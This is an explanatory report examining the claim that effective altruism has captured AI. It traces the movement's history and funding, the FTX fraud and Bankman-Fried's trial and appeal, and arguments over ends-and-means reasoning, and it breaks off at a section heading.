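# The FTX collapse, the OpenAI board crisis and the claim that effective altruism has captured AI

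## What is effective altruism, and what does it mean to say that it has captured AI?

Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to work out how time and money can do the most good, and then act on their conclusions. It began among philosophers and students in Oxford around 2009 and first focused on charity. Part of the movement has since turned to the dangers of advanced AI, and some adherents now work in AI companies, policy institutes and government. The capture narrative is critics' claim that a coordinated and partly hidden effective altruist network has gained, or seeks, control of AI companies or AI policy.

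In November 2022 the crypto exchange FTX collapsed, and Sam Bankman-Fried, effective altruism's best-known donor, lost his fortune. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI, which included two people who had worked in the movement, fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. Critics combined the two events into one story, which opponents of AI bills then adopted. According to *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff, 2025), the White House adviser David Sacks and OpenAI's Jason Kwon alleged in October 2025 that some safety groups served their own interests or those of hidden billionaires. In September 2026 the Trump administration attacked effective altruism by name. That autumn other critics attacked the movement for being too close to the AI companies.

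### From malaria nets to AI

Most effective altruists trace their ideas to a 1972 essay by the philosopher Peter Singer, according to Levov's *Getting Good* (2026). Singer argued that anyone who passes a child drowning in a shallow pond ought to wade in, even if it muddies their clothes, and that people in rich countries are in much the same position with respect to poor people far away. In 2009 the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill helped to found an organisation based on this idea, Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. A careers service, 80,000 Hours, followed in 2011. The two groups needed a parent charity, and in December of that year seventeen people voted to call it the Centre for Effective Altruism. MacAskill thought the idea was too abstract to catch on, but two others involved disagreed, and it did catch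 on.

In *The Definition of Effective Altruism*, MacAskill (2019) defines the term in two parts. The first is the intellectual project of using evidence and careful reasoning to work out how to maximise the good with a given unit of resources, where "the good" means, as a working assumption, everyone's wellbeing counted equally. The second is the practical project of acting on the results. MacAskill left out any duty to sacrifice, partly because 80 per cent of the movement's leaders in a 2015 survey wanted it left out. The definition specifies a method but no cause, so one person applying it can end up working on malaria nets and another on machine learning.

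Two lines of reasoning led from the method to AI. One is longtermism, the view that protecting future generations should be a top moral priority. Its premises are that future people matter as much as people alive now, that there may be vastly more of them, and that present choices can affect how their lives go. If so, the loss from human extinction would be far greater than the lives of those who die in it, and even a small reduction in its probability would be very valuable. MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* presented this argument to general readers in August 2022, three months before FTX failed.

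The other line of argument is about where money does the most good. Coefficient Giving (2025), the grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, compares causes by their importance, how little money they already attract, and how much additional money could achieve. Hardly any other philanthropist funded AI safety when it began to do so in 2015, which counted in the cause's favour. AI safety here means work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, and its advocates may or may not belong to effective altruism. Moving from malaria nets to AI did mean relying less on measurement. Researchers can count malaria deaths, but Coefficient Giving concedes that formal cost-effectiveness analysis is less useful for global catastrophes and that it relies more on judgement there, which leaves room for objections from anyone who distrusts the people making those judgements.

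The movement continued to work on its older causes. MacAskill's list of its achievements for 2016 includes bed nets for 6.5 million children, cage-free conditions for 360 million hens, and help in making technical AI safety a mainstream research area.

*How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) describes adherents who believe both that AI could greatly benefit humanity and that it could destroy it, and who therefore want to work on safety at the companies developing the strongest systems. Dario Amodei, who now heads the AI company Anthropic, described such a job on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2017, when he worked at OpenAI. He was on a safety team of two that was about to become three, and he also worked on how AI developers might cooperate with one another and with policymakers. The same reasoning applies to careers in government,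 since helping to write rules is a high-impact job if those rules will shape how safely companies build AI. MacAskill wrote that by 2019 thousands of people had chosen careers based at least partly on effective altruist ideas, including careers in think tanks and party politics.

### The main funder

The movement's largest source of money for AI work began as a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Their joint project became independent as Open Philanthropy in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). It renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025, saying it wanted to serve many donors. By then it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away more than $4 billion and had also begun to direct other people's money.

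Coefficient Giving's spending on AI has grown rapidly. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training and recruiting people for the field) of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and projects more than $1 billion for 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. As recently as March, Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) had warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026. Neither document gives a separate total for policy work, the figure most needed to support a charge of political influence.

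Coefficient Giving is by far the largest funder of AI safety. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest on the effective altruism movement's own forum, estimates that it made $400 million in AI safety grants in 2025, which is somewhat more than the funder's own count. The bulletin puts the second-largest funder, Longview Philanthropy, at $60 million. Coefficient Giving also funds the movement itself. Under its former name, Open Philanthropy, it recommended a grant of about $23 million to support the Centre for Effective Altruism. It also funds training that leads to jobs in AI safety. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, a training programme whose first cohort had five fellows. MATS now trains around 100 scholars at a time, and the funder's chief executive says its alumni make up a "meaningful portion" of the safety staff at some of the biggest companies and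 government institutes.

### Capture, in economics and in politics

Political economists use "regulatory capture" fairly narrowly, to mean that regulation comes to serve the industry being regulated. In George Stigler's classic 1971 account, an industry obtains regulation and shapes it for its own benefit. A few firms gain a lot from a licence requirement that keeps rivals out, while each consumer loses too little to fight it. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss later proposed a stricter test, under which rules must repeatedly favour the regulated industry over the public interest, and the industry must have caused this through its own intent and action. James Kwak's "cultural capture" describes a softer mechanism, in which regulators absorb an industry's outlook because they mix with its people and admire them.

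This model fits well with the popular suspicion that AI companies talk up the danger of their products so that governments will trust a few large firms with them and shut out everyone else. The blogger Scott Alexander, who is sympathetic to the movement, tries to refute this suspicion in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026). He argues that experts with no stake in the companies give the same warnings, and that Amodei was discussing the risk from superintelligence in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. This is good evidence that the fear is sincere, but weaker evidence against the theory of capture, because a licensing rule can protect established firms even when their leaders are sincere.

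The charge against effective altruism replaces the industry in Stigler's theory of capture with an ideology. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that the Pentagon official Emil Michael said the push for AI safety comes from a "deep-rooted ideology", and that Sacks calls the organisations behind it the "Doomer Industrial Complex". (A doomer, in this hostile usage, is someone who thinks advanced AI may destroy humanity.) Because an ideology has no market share to defend, its supposed gain is influence. Companies, which do the capturing in the economists' version, are among the captured in this one.

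That makes the charge harder to check. An economist who suspects ordinary capture can look at prices, profits and the number of new entrants. Someone who suspects capture by an ideology tends to rely on who paid, hired, befriended or married whom. Inferring people's aims or loyalties from such connections is an argument from association, which can help an investigator decide where to look but cannot show what anyone did.

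### Five claims inside one story

The capture narrative bundles together five claims, any of which could be true while others are false.

1. **Shared ideology:** the people concerned hold effective altruist views, and these views guide what they do about AI.
2. **Concealment:** they hide those views, or the money and ties that go with them.
3. **Coordination:** they act on a common plan.
4. **Control:** they determine what AI companies or governments decide.
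5. **Profit:** they or their funders make money from the result.

The word "capture" depends on the fourth claim. Many churches, trade unions and lobbies have a shared creed, a plan and paid staff, but people don't say they have captured a government until it starts doing what they want.

It is easy to show that people share an ideology when they avow it, for example by taking the Giving What We Can pledge or arguing from longtermist premises in print. Worry about AI is much weaker evidence. Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties, in which more than half saw at least a 10 per cent chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power. Most of them are presumably not effective altruists. Disagreement inside the movement also counts against the claim. Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, writes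 that many members, even in AI safety, do not share the view that AI will kill everyone. The difficult cases are people who are close to the movement but don't identify with it, and these have to be judged by conduct rather than labels. Scribner notes that *Time* found deep ties to the movement among Anthropic's early staff and funders, though neither Dario Amodei nor Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, has identified as an effective altruist. The philosopher Émile Torres, a fierce critic of the movement, nonetheless counts Dario Amodei among its very first members in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (Torres, 2026).

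Silence alone does not show concealment. The claim needs evidence of deception, such as a false denial, a grant routed to disguise its source, or an instruction to staff to keep an affiliation quiet. Open records count against it. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* found 226 grants for 2025 in Coefficient Giving's public listings, but its compiler did not know how much the funder had given in unpublished grants. The funder's change of name is also ambiguous. The announcement includes the old name in its headline, which suggests that the funder was not trying to hide the connection, but it never uses the words "effective altruism". An organization can drop a damaged label without deceiving people about who it is.

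The best evidence of coordination would be messages, joint plans, or conditions that a funder attached to its grants. Similar statements made at the same time are weak evidence, because people who read the same books often react alike. Jacob Coxon, a young researcher, left Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning that spread very widely. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026), a veteran AI researcher, argues that Coxon already belonged to an "organized ideological group" and that the warning was part of its media strategy. Even if Coxon was already a member, Goertzel would still have to show that others planned the publicity with Coxon to establish coordination.

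Public quarrels and rival strategies would be evidence against a common plan. Coefficient Giving's chief executive denies having a single theory of how to make AI go well, and warns against treating grantees like subcontractors. But the funder also sees part of its job as helping to create organisations it thinks should exist. This is a form of open coordination through funding, and it is fair to ask how far it influences policy.

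To establish control, one would have to start from a specific decision and find out what the supposed network wanted, who opposed it, and whether the outcome would have been different without it. Board seats, government posts and large grants, such as the $30 million that Open Philanthropy reportedly gave OpenAI in 2017, create an opportunity for influence but don't show how anyone used it. The decisions the network lost matter as much as those it won. In Alexander's account of OpenAI's early years, Amodei led a faction that put safety first, but it usually lost to the business-minded faction of Greg Brockman, the company's president.

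The evidence on profit is mixed, partly because "profit" can mean private wealth or money for the movement's causes. Some individuals have risked or given up wealth. Alexander recalls that Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity. Coxon resigned two months before a grant of shares vested. The movement itself, however, may gain a great deal of money. Torres expected Anthropic's stock market flotation to bring the movement billions, and *Qu'est-ce que l'altruisme efficace ?* (Olessa-Daragon and Mekkaoui, 2026) cites an estimate that the company could steer up to $156 billion into philanthropy, though nobody knows what share would reach effective altruist causes. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) criticises the movement because its money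 increasingly goes to other effective altruists, and Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement has grown too close to the companies. To prove a profit motive, a critic would have to show that the hope of money changed what people advised or funded. Even without that proof, a movement that hopes for large gifts out of Anthropic shares has a conflict of interest wherever a safety measure would lower their value.

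## What tied Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud to effective altruism and to AI?

Sam Bankman-Fried went into finance after a founder of effective altruism suggested that he could do more good by earning money to give away than by working for a charity. By 2022 he was funding the movement's causes and American election campaigns, and had bought a large stake in the AI company Anthropic. Much of the money belonged to customers of his exchange, FTX.

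### How customers' deposits reached Alameda

Bankman-Fried founded a trading firm, Alameda Research, in 2017 and FTX in 2019, and he controlled both. FTX held money and cryptocurrency for customers who traded on its platform. Alameda traded for its own profit. It was also FTX's largest customer and main market maker, constantly offering to buy and sell so that other customers could always find someone to trade with. In *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried*, Judge Barrington Parker (2026) gives the federal appeals court's account of how the two firms' money became mixed. The account draws on the trial evidence, read in the light most favourable to the prosecution, as is usual in an appeal against a jury's verdict.

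Gary Wang, FTX's co-founder and chief technology officer, told the jury that some of the money customers thought they were depositing with FTX went into Alameda's bank account instead. Alameda's subsidiary North Dimension had a bank account for this purpose, and Alameda spent deposits that arrived there.

The rest left through FTX's software. Market makers need credit, so it was normal for FTX to let Alameda run a negative balance. But Wang testified that he and Bankman-Fried also wrote "special privileges" into the code, which let Alameda withdraw unlimited amounts and gave it a $65 billion credit line. FTX had far less than that of its own to lend, so when Alameda drew heavily on the credit line, it was taking other customers' deposits.

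Customers had no way of knowing this. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York (*Samuel Bankman-Fried Sentenced To 25 Years In Prison*), Bankman-Fried repeatedly told them that FTX kept their deposits safe and separate from company assets, and that Alameda got no special treatment.

The arrangement failed when crypto prices fell. In late 2021 Alameda's assets had exceeded its debts by more than $40 billion. By June 2022 the difference had shrunk to about $10 billion, and its lenders began to recall their loans. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda by then, testified that Bankman-Fried told her to repay them with FTX customers' money and to send one lender a false balance sheet. On 2 November a crypto news site published a version of Alameda's real finances. Customers rushed to withdraw their money, FTX could not pay them, and on 11 November it filed for bankruptcy.

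Bankman-Fried still calls FTX's collapse a run on the bank. But a bank's customers know it lends out their deposits, and FTX had told its customers that it did not lend out theirs.

### The verdict and the appeal

In November 2023, after a four-week trial, a jury convicted Bankman-Fried on all seven counts: two of wire fraud, two of conspiracy to commit wire fraud, and one each of conspiracy to commit securities fraud, commodities fraud and money laundering. In March 2024 Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit about $11 billion. The U.S. Attorney's Office put the losses at more than $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors in FTX and $1.3 billion for Alameda's lenders.

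Bankman-Fried testified that he had learned only in October 2022 that Alameda owed FTX $8 billion, and that he had believed Alameda could cover it. Other witnesses contradicted him. Nishad Singh, FTX's head of engineering, said that Bankman-Fried was "unsurprised" to hear that Alameda was borrowing $13 billion. FTX's general counsel said that Bankman-Fried had asked him to invent legal justifications for the missing money. At sentencing, Kaplan found that Bankman-Fried had lied under oath three times. One of these lies was his claim not to have known until that autumn that Alameda had spent customers' deposits, according to *Second Circuit rejects Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal*, by the crypto critic Molly White, and earlier reporting.

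Bankman-Fried's main argument on appeal was that FTX had only run short of cash. He said its investments were sound and would in time have repaid everyone in full, but that Kaplan had stopped him from proving it. The appeals court rejected this argument on 12 June 2026. In *Kousisis v. United States*, decided after the trial, the Supreme Court had held that someone who uses a material lie to get another person's money commits fraud whether or not he means to leave the victim poorer. On that view, the fraud was complete once the deposits went to Alameda, and what the investments later earned is irrelevant. The same reasoning would rule out the defense that the money was going to good causes.

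Customers have received more dollars than they lost. EconoTimes' *Bankman-Fried's $11.02 Billion Forfeiture Stands Apart From FTX Payouts* (2026) puts cumulative payments on approved customer claims at 105 per cent. But the bankruptcy court valued those claims at the prices of 11 November 2022, when the market was very low, so anyone who held bitcoin on FTX missed all of its later rise. Some disputed claims remain unsettled.

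On 10 September 2026, Bankman-Fried asked the Supreme Court to hear his case. He asks whether prosecutors in such a case may present evidence of victims' losses and whether the forfeiture is an unconstitutional fine, according to Law360's *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction*. As of late October, the government's response was due on 16 November and the docket gave no date for a decision. Bankman-Fried has also asked President Trump for a kind of pardon that would restore rights such as voting after he has served his sentence.

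### Earning to give

Bankman-Fried was a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, interested in animal welfare, when he met William MacAskill. MacAskill was then promoting "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. Bankman-Fried took a job at the trading firm Jane Street and gave a large part of his pay to charity. In 2017 he worked briefly for the Centre for Effective Altruism before starting Alameda, whose early staff and lenders came largely from the movement. He sat on the Centre's board until 2019.

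So Bankman-Fried was not an outsider who had bought his way into effective altruism with donations. It is harder to tell whether his beliefs contributed to the fraud. The best evidence that they did is Ellison's testimony. She told the jury that he called himself a utilitarian, someone who judges acts only by how much good they produce, and that he thought utilitarianism did not justify rules against lying and stealing. He had also told her that he would toss a coin that might destroy the world, as long as winning would make the world more than twice as good. This is expected value reasoning, which multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability. Effective altruists use it routinely, though usually to choose between charities. Kaplan took Bankman-Fried's appetite for risk seriously enough to say at sentencing that there was a real risk of his doing "something very bad in the future",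 according to InvestmentNews' *Bankman-Fried gets 25 years in prison for FTX fraud*.

But MacAskill and other leaders of the movement had argued in print, well before the collapse, against doing harm for good ends. Customers' money also went on expensive property, celebrity endorsements and lavish living, none of which the philosophy recommends. Ellison's testimony makes it plausible that Bankman-Fried used utilitarian arguments to excuse what he was doing, but it is not evidence that the movement taught him to steal. Traders with no philosophy have misused client money in much the same way.

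### The FTX Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund, the longtermist grantmaking arm of Bankman-Fried's foundation, opened in February 2022. Nick Beckstead, a philosopher formerly at Open Philanthropy, ran it, and MacAskill advised it. The fund hoped to give away at least $100 million in its first year and perhaps as much as $1 billion. TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried Years Before FTX Collapsed* reports that the fund gave more than $160 million to effective altruist causes in under nine months, including more than $33 million to organisations connected to MacAskill.

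AI was one of several causes that Bankman-Fried and his colleagues funded, alongside work on pandemics and the growth of the effective altruism movement. In December 2022, the New York Times counted more than $530 million in their AI grants and investments. About $500 million of that was the stake in Anthropic, which leaves roughly $30 million for research groups, think tanks and individuals. If nearly all of the $30 million came through the Future Fund, about a fifth of the fund's money went to AI.

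Even so, $30 million was a large sum for so small a field. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco that later campaigned for AI legislation, received about $6.5 million from FTX sources in 2022. The fund's staff resigned together on 10 November, the day before the bankruptcy, and warned grantees that the fund probably could not honour many of its promises.

### Pandemics, Oregon and crypto rules

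Bankman-Fried gave about $40 million to candidates and political committees under his own name in the 2022 election cycle, most of it to Democrats. Prosecutors alleged that he used more than $100 million of customers' money for political contributions in total, and they counted over 300 donations. Some were made under other people's names. Singh testified that he signed blank cheques, which helped to hide that the money came from FTX customers. Another executive, Ryan Salame, gave more than $20 million, mainly to Republicans, and later pleaded guilty to conspiring to make unlawful contributions. Prosecutors dropped the campaign-finance charge against Bankman-Fried before trial because the Bahamas, which had extradited him, had not agreed to it.

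The donations served two quite different aims, and accounts of his influence often run them together.

One of Bankman-Fried's aims, preventing the next pandemic, came from effective altruism. Guarding Against Pandemics, a lobbying group led by his brother Gabriel, urged Congress to spend tens of billions of dollars on vaccines, early detection and protective equipment, but Congress did not provide the money. Protect Our Future, a political committee that Bankman-Fried largely funded, backed candidates who it thought would support such spending. It spent the most on Carrick Flynn, who ran in the Democratic primary for a new congressional seat in Oregon in May 2022. The total was more than $10 million, an unusually large sum for a House primary. Flynn was an effective altruist who had worked on AI governance at Oxford and Georgetown, but he campaigned mainly on pandemics and said that he had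 never met Bankman-Fried. Rivals accused a crypto billionaire of trying to buy the seat, and Flynn lost to Andrea Salinas with about half her share of the vote.

The other aim was commercial. Bankman-Fried testified to Congress and met regulators to seek federal crypto rules that suited FTX. He supported a Senate bill that would have put trading in the main cryptocurrencies under the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which was smaller than the Securities and Exchange Commission and which the industry expected to be friendlier. FTX also asked the futures commission to let it handle customers' leveraged trades directly, without brokers. Others in crypto complained that the bill would burden trading software that no company runs, while a big exchange like FTX could easily comply. This is what economists ordinarily mean by regulatory capture. The bill never came to a vote.

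The two aims helped each other. A donor who cares about pandemics gets meetings that a crypto lobbyist might not, and Bankman-Fried's reputation for selflessness probably made his advice on crypto more welcome. But there was no comparable campaign for AI rules. Bankman-Fried and a few FTX executives hid the political donations, and as far as the trial evidence shows, the movement's organisations were not involved.

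### The Anthropic shares

FTX's largest commitment to AI was an investment in Anthropic. In April 2022 Anthropic, then about a year old, announced that it had raised $580 million in a round led by Bankman-Fried, with about $500 million coming from his companies. He was known to worry about AI safety, and Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI partly over the same concern, but the investment was also a bet on a promising company.

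The Anthropic shares carried no votes, and Bankman-Fried did not get a seat on the board. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since said that he saw enough warning signs about Bankman-Fried to want to keep him at a distance from the company's decisions. The terms of the investment support that account, though it is a convenient one to give afterwards. Anthropic depended on the money, which made up most of the funding round, and a founder may well listen to an investor of that size, but Bankman-Fried had no formal power to direct the company.

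After the bankruptcy, the Anthropic shares belonged to the FTX estate, which had to raise cash for creditors. By early 2024 they made up just under 8 per cent of the company. The estate sold about two-thirds of them that March for $884 million and the rest a few months later for about $450 million. The largest buyer was a company linked to Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund Mubadala. Jane Street, Bankman-Fried's old employer, also bought some. White notes that the Anthropic investment helped substantially to repay FTX's customers.

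Neither Bankman-Fried nor the FTX estate has held any part of Anthropic since the sale, though Anthropic's political opponents later held the connection against it. The profit went to creditors, not to the effective altruism movement.

### What the movement's leaders had been told

The evidence most damaging to effective altruism concerns what its leaders heard about Bankman-Fried before they took his money. In early 2018 about half of Alameda's employees quit. One of them, Ben West (2023), recalls in *Some Comments on the Recent FTX TIME Article* that he thought at the time that the firm had failed. Several who left were effective altruists, and they told others in the movement why they had quit.

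A TIME investigation published in March 2023 found that several leaders knew of the complaints by 2019, including MacAskill, Beckstead and Holden Karnofsky, later co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy. The investigation relied on documents from the period and interviews with seven people familiar with the matter. According to TIME's sources, people repeatedly told MacAskill and Beckstead that Bankman-Fried was untrustworthy, had inappropriate sexual relationships with subordinates, and refused to adopt standard business practices. The leaders apparently played down the warnings. Beckstead later ran Bankman-Fried's grantmaking, and MacAskill advised it.

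MacAskill declined to discuss his recollections with TIME while an independent investigation was under way, and Karnofsky did not respond to the magazine's questions. The Centre for Effective Altruism would not tell TIME why Bankman-Fried had left its board. When MacAskill spoke at length in April 2024, he said he had badly misjudged Bankman-Fried but had not suspected fraud.

The people who left Alameda in early 2018 described Bankman-Fried as a reckless and dishonest manager of a small trading firm. They could not have warned anyone about the theft of FTX deposits, because FTX did not open until 2019. Professional investors who later put money into FTX also missed the fraud, though they had better access to its accounts than effective altruism's philosophers did. But a charity deciding whether to tie its name and budget to one donor does not need proof of a crime. Repeated reports of dishonesty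 from his former colleagues were a good reason to investigate, and there is little sign that anyone did so thoroughly.

Official inquiries have mostly examined what the movement's main charity did after FTX failed. Effective Ventures, the parent organisation of the Centre for Effective Altruism, reported itself to Britain's charity regulator after the bankruptcy, and the regulator opened an inquiry in December 2022. Civil Society's *Regulator ends investigation into charity backed by failed crypto platform* (2024) reports that the British charity had received more than £3 million from FTX. Two of its trustees, MacAskill and Beckstead, also had roles at the FTX Foundation.

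The Charity Commission's *Charity Inquiry*, published in May 2024, cleared the trustees of misconduct, finding that they had acted quickly to protect the charity's money and had complied with their legal duties. Effective Ventures (2024) welcomed the result, pointing out that it had ringfenced the FTX funds and kept trustees with a conflict of interest out of decisions about them. But the commission also criticised how the charity had worked before the collapse. Protos' *Probe finds Effective Ventures charity acted 'diligently' after FTX collapse* reports that it was sometimes unclear whether the two trustees were acting for the charity or for the FTX Foundation. The charity had no formal process for identifying such conflicts, although the commission found no evidence that the conflicts had harmed the charity. Both men left the board during the inquiry.

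In December 2023 the British and American arms of Effective Ventures also settled with the FTX estate, agreeing to pay back about $26.8 million, everything they had received from FTX and its affiliates in 2022. Mintz, a law firm the charity hired, found no evidence that anyone at the charity had known of the fraud. Effective Ventures published only a summary of Mintz's report, so outsiders cannot check that finding.

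No witness at the trial and no public inquiry has produced evidence that the movement's leaders outside Bankman-Fried's companies knew he was taking customers' deposits. Some of them knew that former colleagues considered him dishonest, but they still let him become one of the movement's largest donors and its most famous member. That was a serious failure of judgement by people who were asking others to trust them about where money should go.

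The case that Bankman-Fried influenced AI policy is much weaker. He lost his fortune nineteen days before OpenAI released ChatGPT and AI became a major political subject, and by the time Congress and the states began to debate AI bills seriously, he was awaiting trial or in prison. He had spent his political money on pandemics and crypto, and he failed to get what he wanted on either. His money had a less direct effect that lasted, because Anthropic had already received his investment and some AI safety groups had used his grants to hire staff and grow. A critic can reasonably say that stolen money helped to build organisations that later took part in the debate over AI. To call that control, the critic would still have to name a decision about AI that came out differently because of him.

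## How did the FTX collapse change what was said about the movement?

Critics of effective altruism had made most of their charges before FTX failed. The collapse gave them a crime and a widely known culprit to cite. Carmichael (2023), in *Questioning the analytical methods of Effective Altruism*, writes that the collapse "re-focused and intensified existing criticisms and suspicions". After November 2022 critics mainly made three charges: that the movement's philosophy permitted fraud, that Bankman-Fried used charity to gain a good name, and that donors' money bought political influence. Only the third leads to the claim that the movement has captured AI.

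### Criticism before the collapse

The philosopher Alice Crary, in *Against ‘Effective Altruism’* (2021), called the movement "a straightforward example of moral corruption", while accepting that many of its members were sincere. In the same year Émile Torres, a former longtermist, published two attacks on longtermism. *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”*, in Current Affairs, describes longtermism as a secular religion that justifies what elites already want. In *Against longtermism*, Torres calls it quite possibly the most dangerous secular belief system in the world, and one of the most influential that few people outside elite universities and Silicon Valley have heard of. Torres was therefore already describing longtermism as a powerful but little-known ideology a year before FTX failed.

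Reporters became interested in the movement's politics in May 2022, when Carrick Flynn ran for Congress in Oregon with money from Bankman-Fried. The Economist's *America’s costliest House race and the ideology that made it so* described a drive to take effective altruism to Washington. *The esoteric social movement behind this cycle’s most expensive house race* (Ward, 2022) called effective altruism a niche philosophy that had transformed philanthropy and was now "coming for Washington".

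Rebecca Ackermann made the case most fully in *Inside effective altruism, where the far future counts a lot more*, which MIT Technology Review published on 17 October 2022, less than four weeks before the bankruptcy. She called the movement a conservative project that put decisions in the hands of a few technocrats. Luke Kemp, a Cambridge researcher on existential risk, told her that a few funders with "a very particular ideology" selected, consciously or not, for ideas they already liked, so researchers had to speak the funders' language to succeed. Timnit Gebru, a leading researcher on AI ethics, found it "very strange" to conclude that the best way to do good was to work on artificial general intelligence while people were starving.

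Ackermann also reported on political spending, including the money behind Flynn's campaign and the more than $18 million that Guarding Against Pandemics and Open Philanthropy's political arm had spent to get a tax for pandemic research onto the California ballot. But she thought the movement was bad at politics. Flynn had lost, one Oregon voter had called him "Mr. Creepy Funds", and effective altruists disagreed about whether to be in politics at all. She described unaccountable donors and a shared ideology, which are both part of the later capture narrative, but she did not claim that the movement had control.

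### Ends and means

Bankman-Fried had a philosophy that people could blame, and he had talked about it constantly. Lewis-Kraus (2022) pointed out in the New Yorker that Bernie Madoff and the executives who ran Enron had no such philosophy.

Some of the first people to blame effective altruism for the collapse were inside the movement. According to *Facebook co-founder blames Sam Bankman-Fried’s ‘effective altruism’ mindset for FTX troubles* (Beaty and Gamboa, 2022), Dustin Moskovitz tweeted that effective altruism had either encouraged Bankman-Fried's unethical behaviour or given him a convenient rationalization for it, and that "either is bad." Moskovitz was the movement's largest remaining donor, so he had good reason to deny that its philosophy played a part.

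Other writers went further. Erik Hoel argued in *FTX*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective, that Bankman-Fried embodied the movement's "hardcore ideals". As the trial began, Malik (2023) wrote that the alleged fraud could not be "fully divorced" from the movement's character or philosophy. The argument behind these claims has five steps.

1. The right action is the one that produces the most good.
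2. Money does a great deal of good when it goes to the best causes, above all when it protects the trillions of people who may live in the future.
3. Someone who can make a fortune and give it away therefore ought to do so.
4. Any harm done in making the fortune is just a cost to subtract from the good.
5. So it is right to take customers' money whenever the expected good is greater than the expected harm.

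Leading effective altruists reject step 4, and had already done so in print. In *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job*, which 80,000 Hours first published in June 2017, William MacAskill and Benjamin Todd advise against taking a job that directly does serious harm, even if the reader thinks it would do more good overall. Their example of harm that nobody may do is fraud by a banker.

MacAskill and Todd give several reasons not to do harm for the sake of a greater good. Harmful acts may violate people's rights. They also have hidden bad effects. For example, a member of a social movement who behaves badly can ruin the reputation of everyone else in it. People who think a harmful act would have enormous benefits have probably overestimated them. And nobody can be certain that only consequences matter, so even a convinced utilitarian should give some weight to ordinary moral rules. MacAskill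 repeated the point on the day FTX filed for bankruptcy, writing that a "clear-thinking EA should strongly oppose 'ends justify the means' reasoning".

This is a good reply to anyone who says that the movement taught fraud. Critics can answer that the rule has exceptions, and that expected-value reasoning can make almost anything an exception. MacAskill and Todd accept that it would be right to kill one person to save 100,000. The version of the article now on the 80,000 Hours site suggests that many people think a harm becomes permissible once the benefits are about 100 times larger.

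Suppose a fraud does as much harm as 10,000 deaths, and the proceeds have a one-in-a-million chance of saving a trillion future people. The expected benefit is a million lives, 100 times the harm, so the fraud meets the threshold. If it had fallen short, a longtermist could have assumed a larger future population, which is why a minimum ratio of benefit to harm does not restrain someone who can make the benefit as large as he likes.

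The article tries to prevent this by warning that the figures assume certainty about the harms and benefits, that real benefits are hugely uncertain, and that people should be especially careful when they stand to gain money or status. Anyone who followed this advice would have left FTX customers' deposits alone. But the advice only works on people who distrust their own estimates, and Bankman-Fried didn't distrust his. New Statesman (2023) reports that MacAskill later acknowledged failing to heed concerns that others could misuse his moral ideas.

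Expected-value reasoning probably explains Bankman-Fried's gambling better than it explains his stealing. In April 2022 he told the 80,000 Hours podcast that a donor should care about the small chance of an enormous success, even if the most likely result was to achieve nothing. Caroline Ellison had written in a blog post that she endorsed "double-or-nothing coin flips and high leverage". Someone who repeatedly stakes his whole fortune on a flip he has a 51 per cent chance of winning increases its expected value each time, but after ten flips he has only about one chance in a thousand of having any money left. A person can accept such bets and still gamble only with his own money. Using customers' deposits takes the further belief that their consent does not matter, which does not follow from expected-value reasoning alone.

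Two milder versions of the charge do not dispute most of the philosophy. Matthews (2022), in *How effective altruism let Sam Bankman-Fried happen*, blamed an immature culture without the safeguards of older charities, rather than earning to give or longtermism as such. An LSE blog post (2022) argued that when a movement treats making money as the first sign of success, its members may stop caring how they make it. It called the worst form of this "moral licensing", in which people feel that the good they do entitles them to behave badly elsewhere.

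The ends-and-means charge later spread to the debate about AI. In October 2024, Crary (2024) said that longtermists consider the risk of extinction so important that preventing it "might justify almost any means", and compared them to twentieth-century dictators with utopias in mind. This is a prediction about what believers would be willing to do. Whether it is true doesn't depend on the movement having money or friends in government, so it cannot show that effective altruists have captured anything. It can, however, make people less willing to believe effective altruists when they deny having captured AI.

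### A good name

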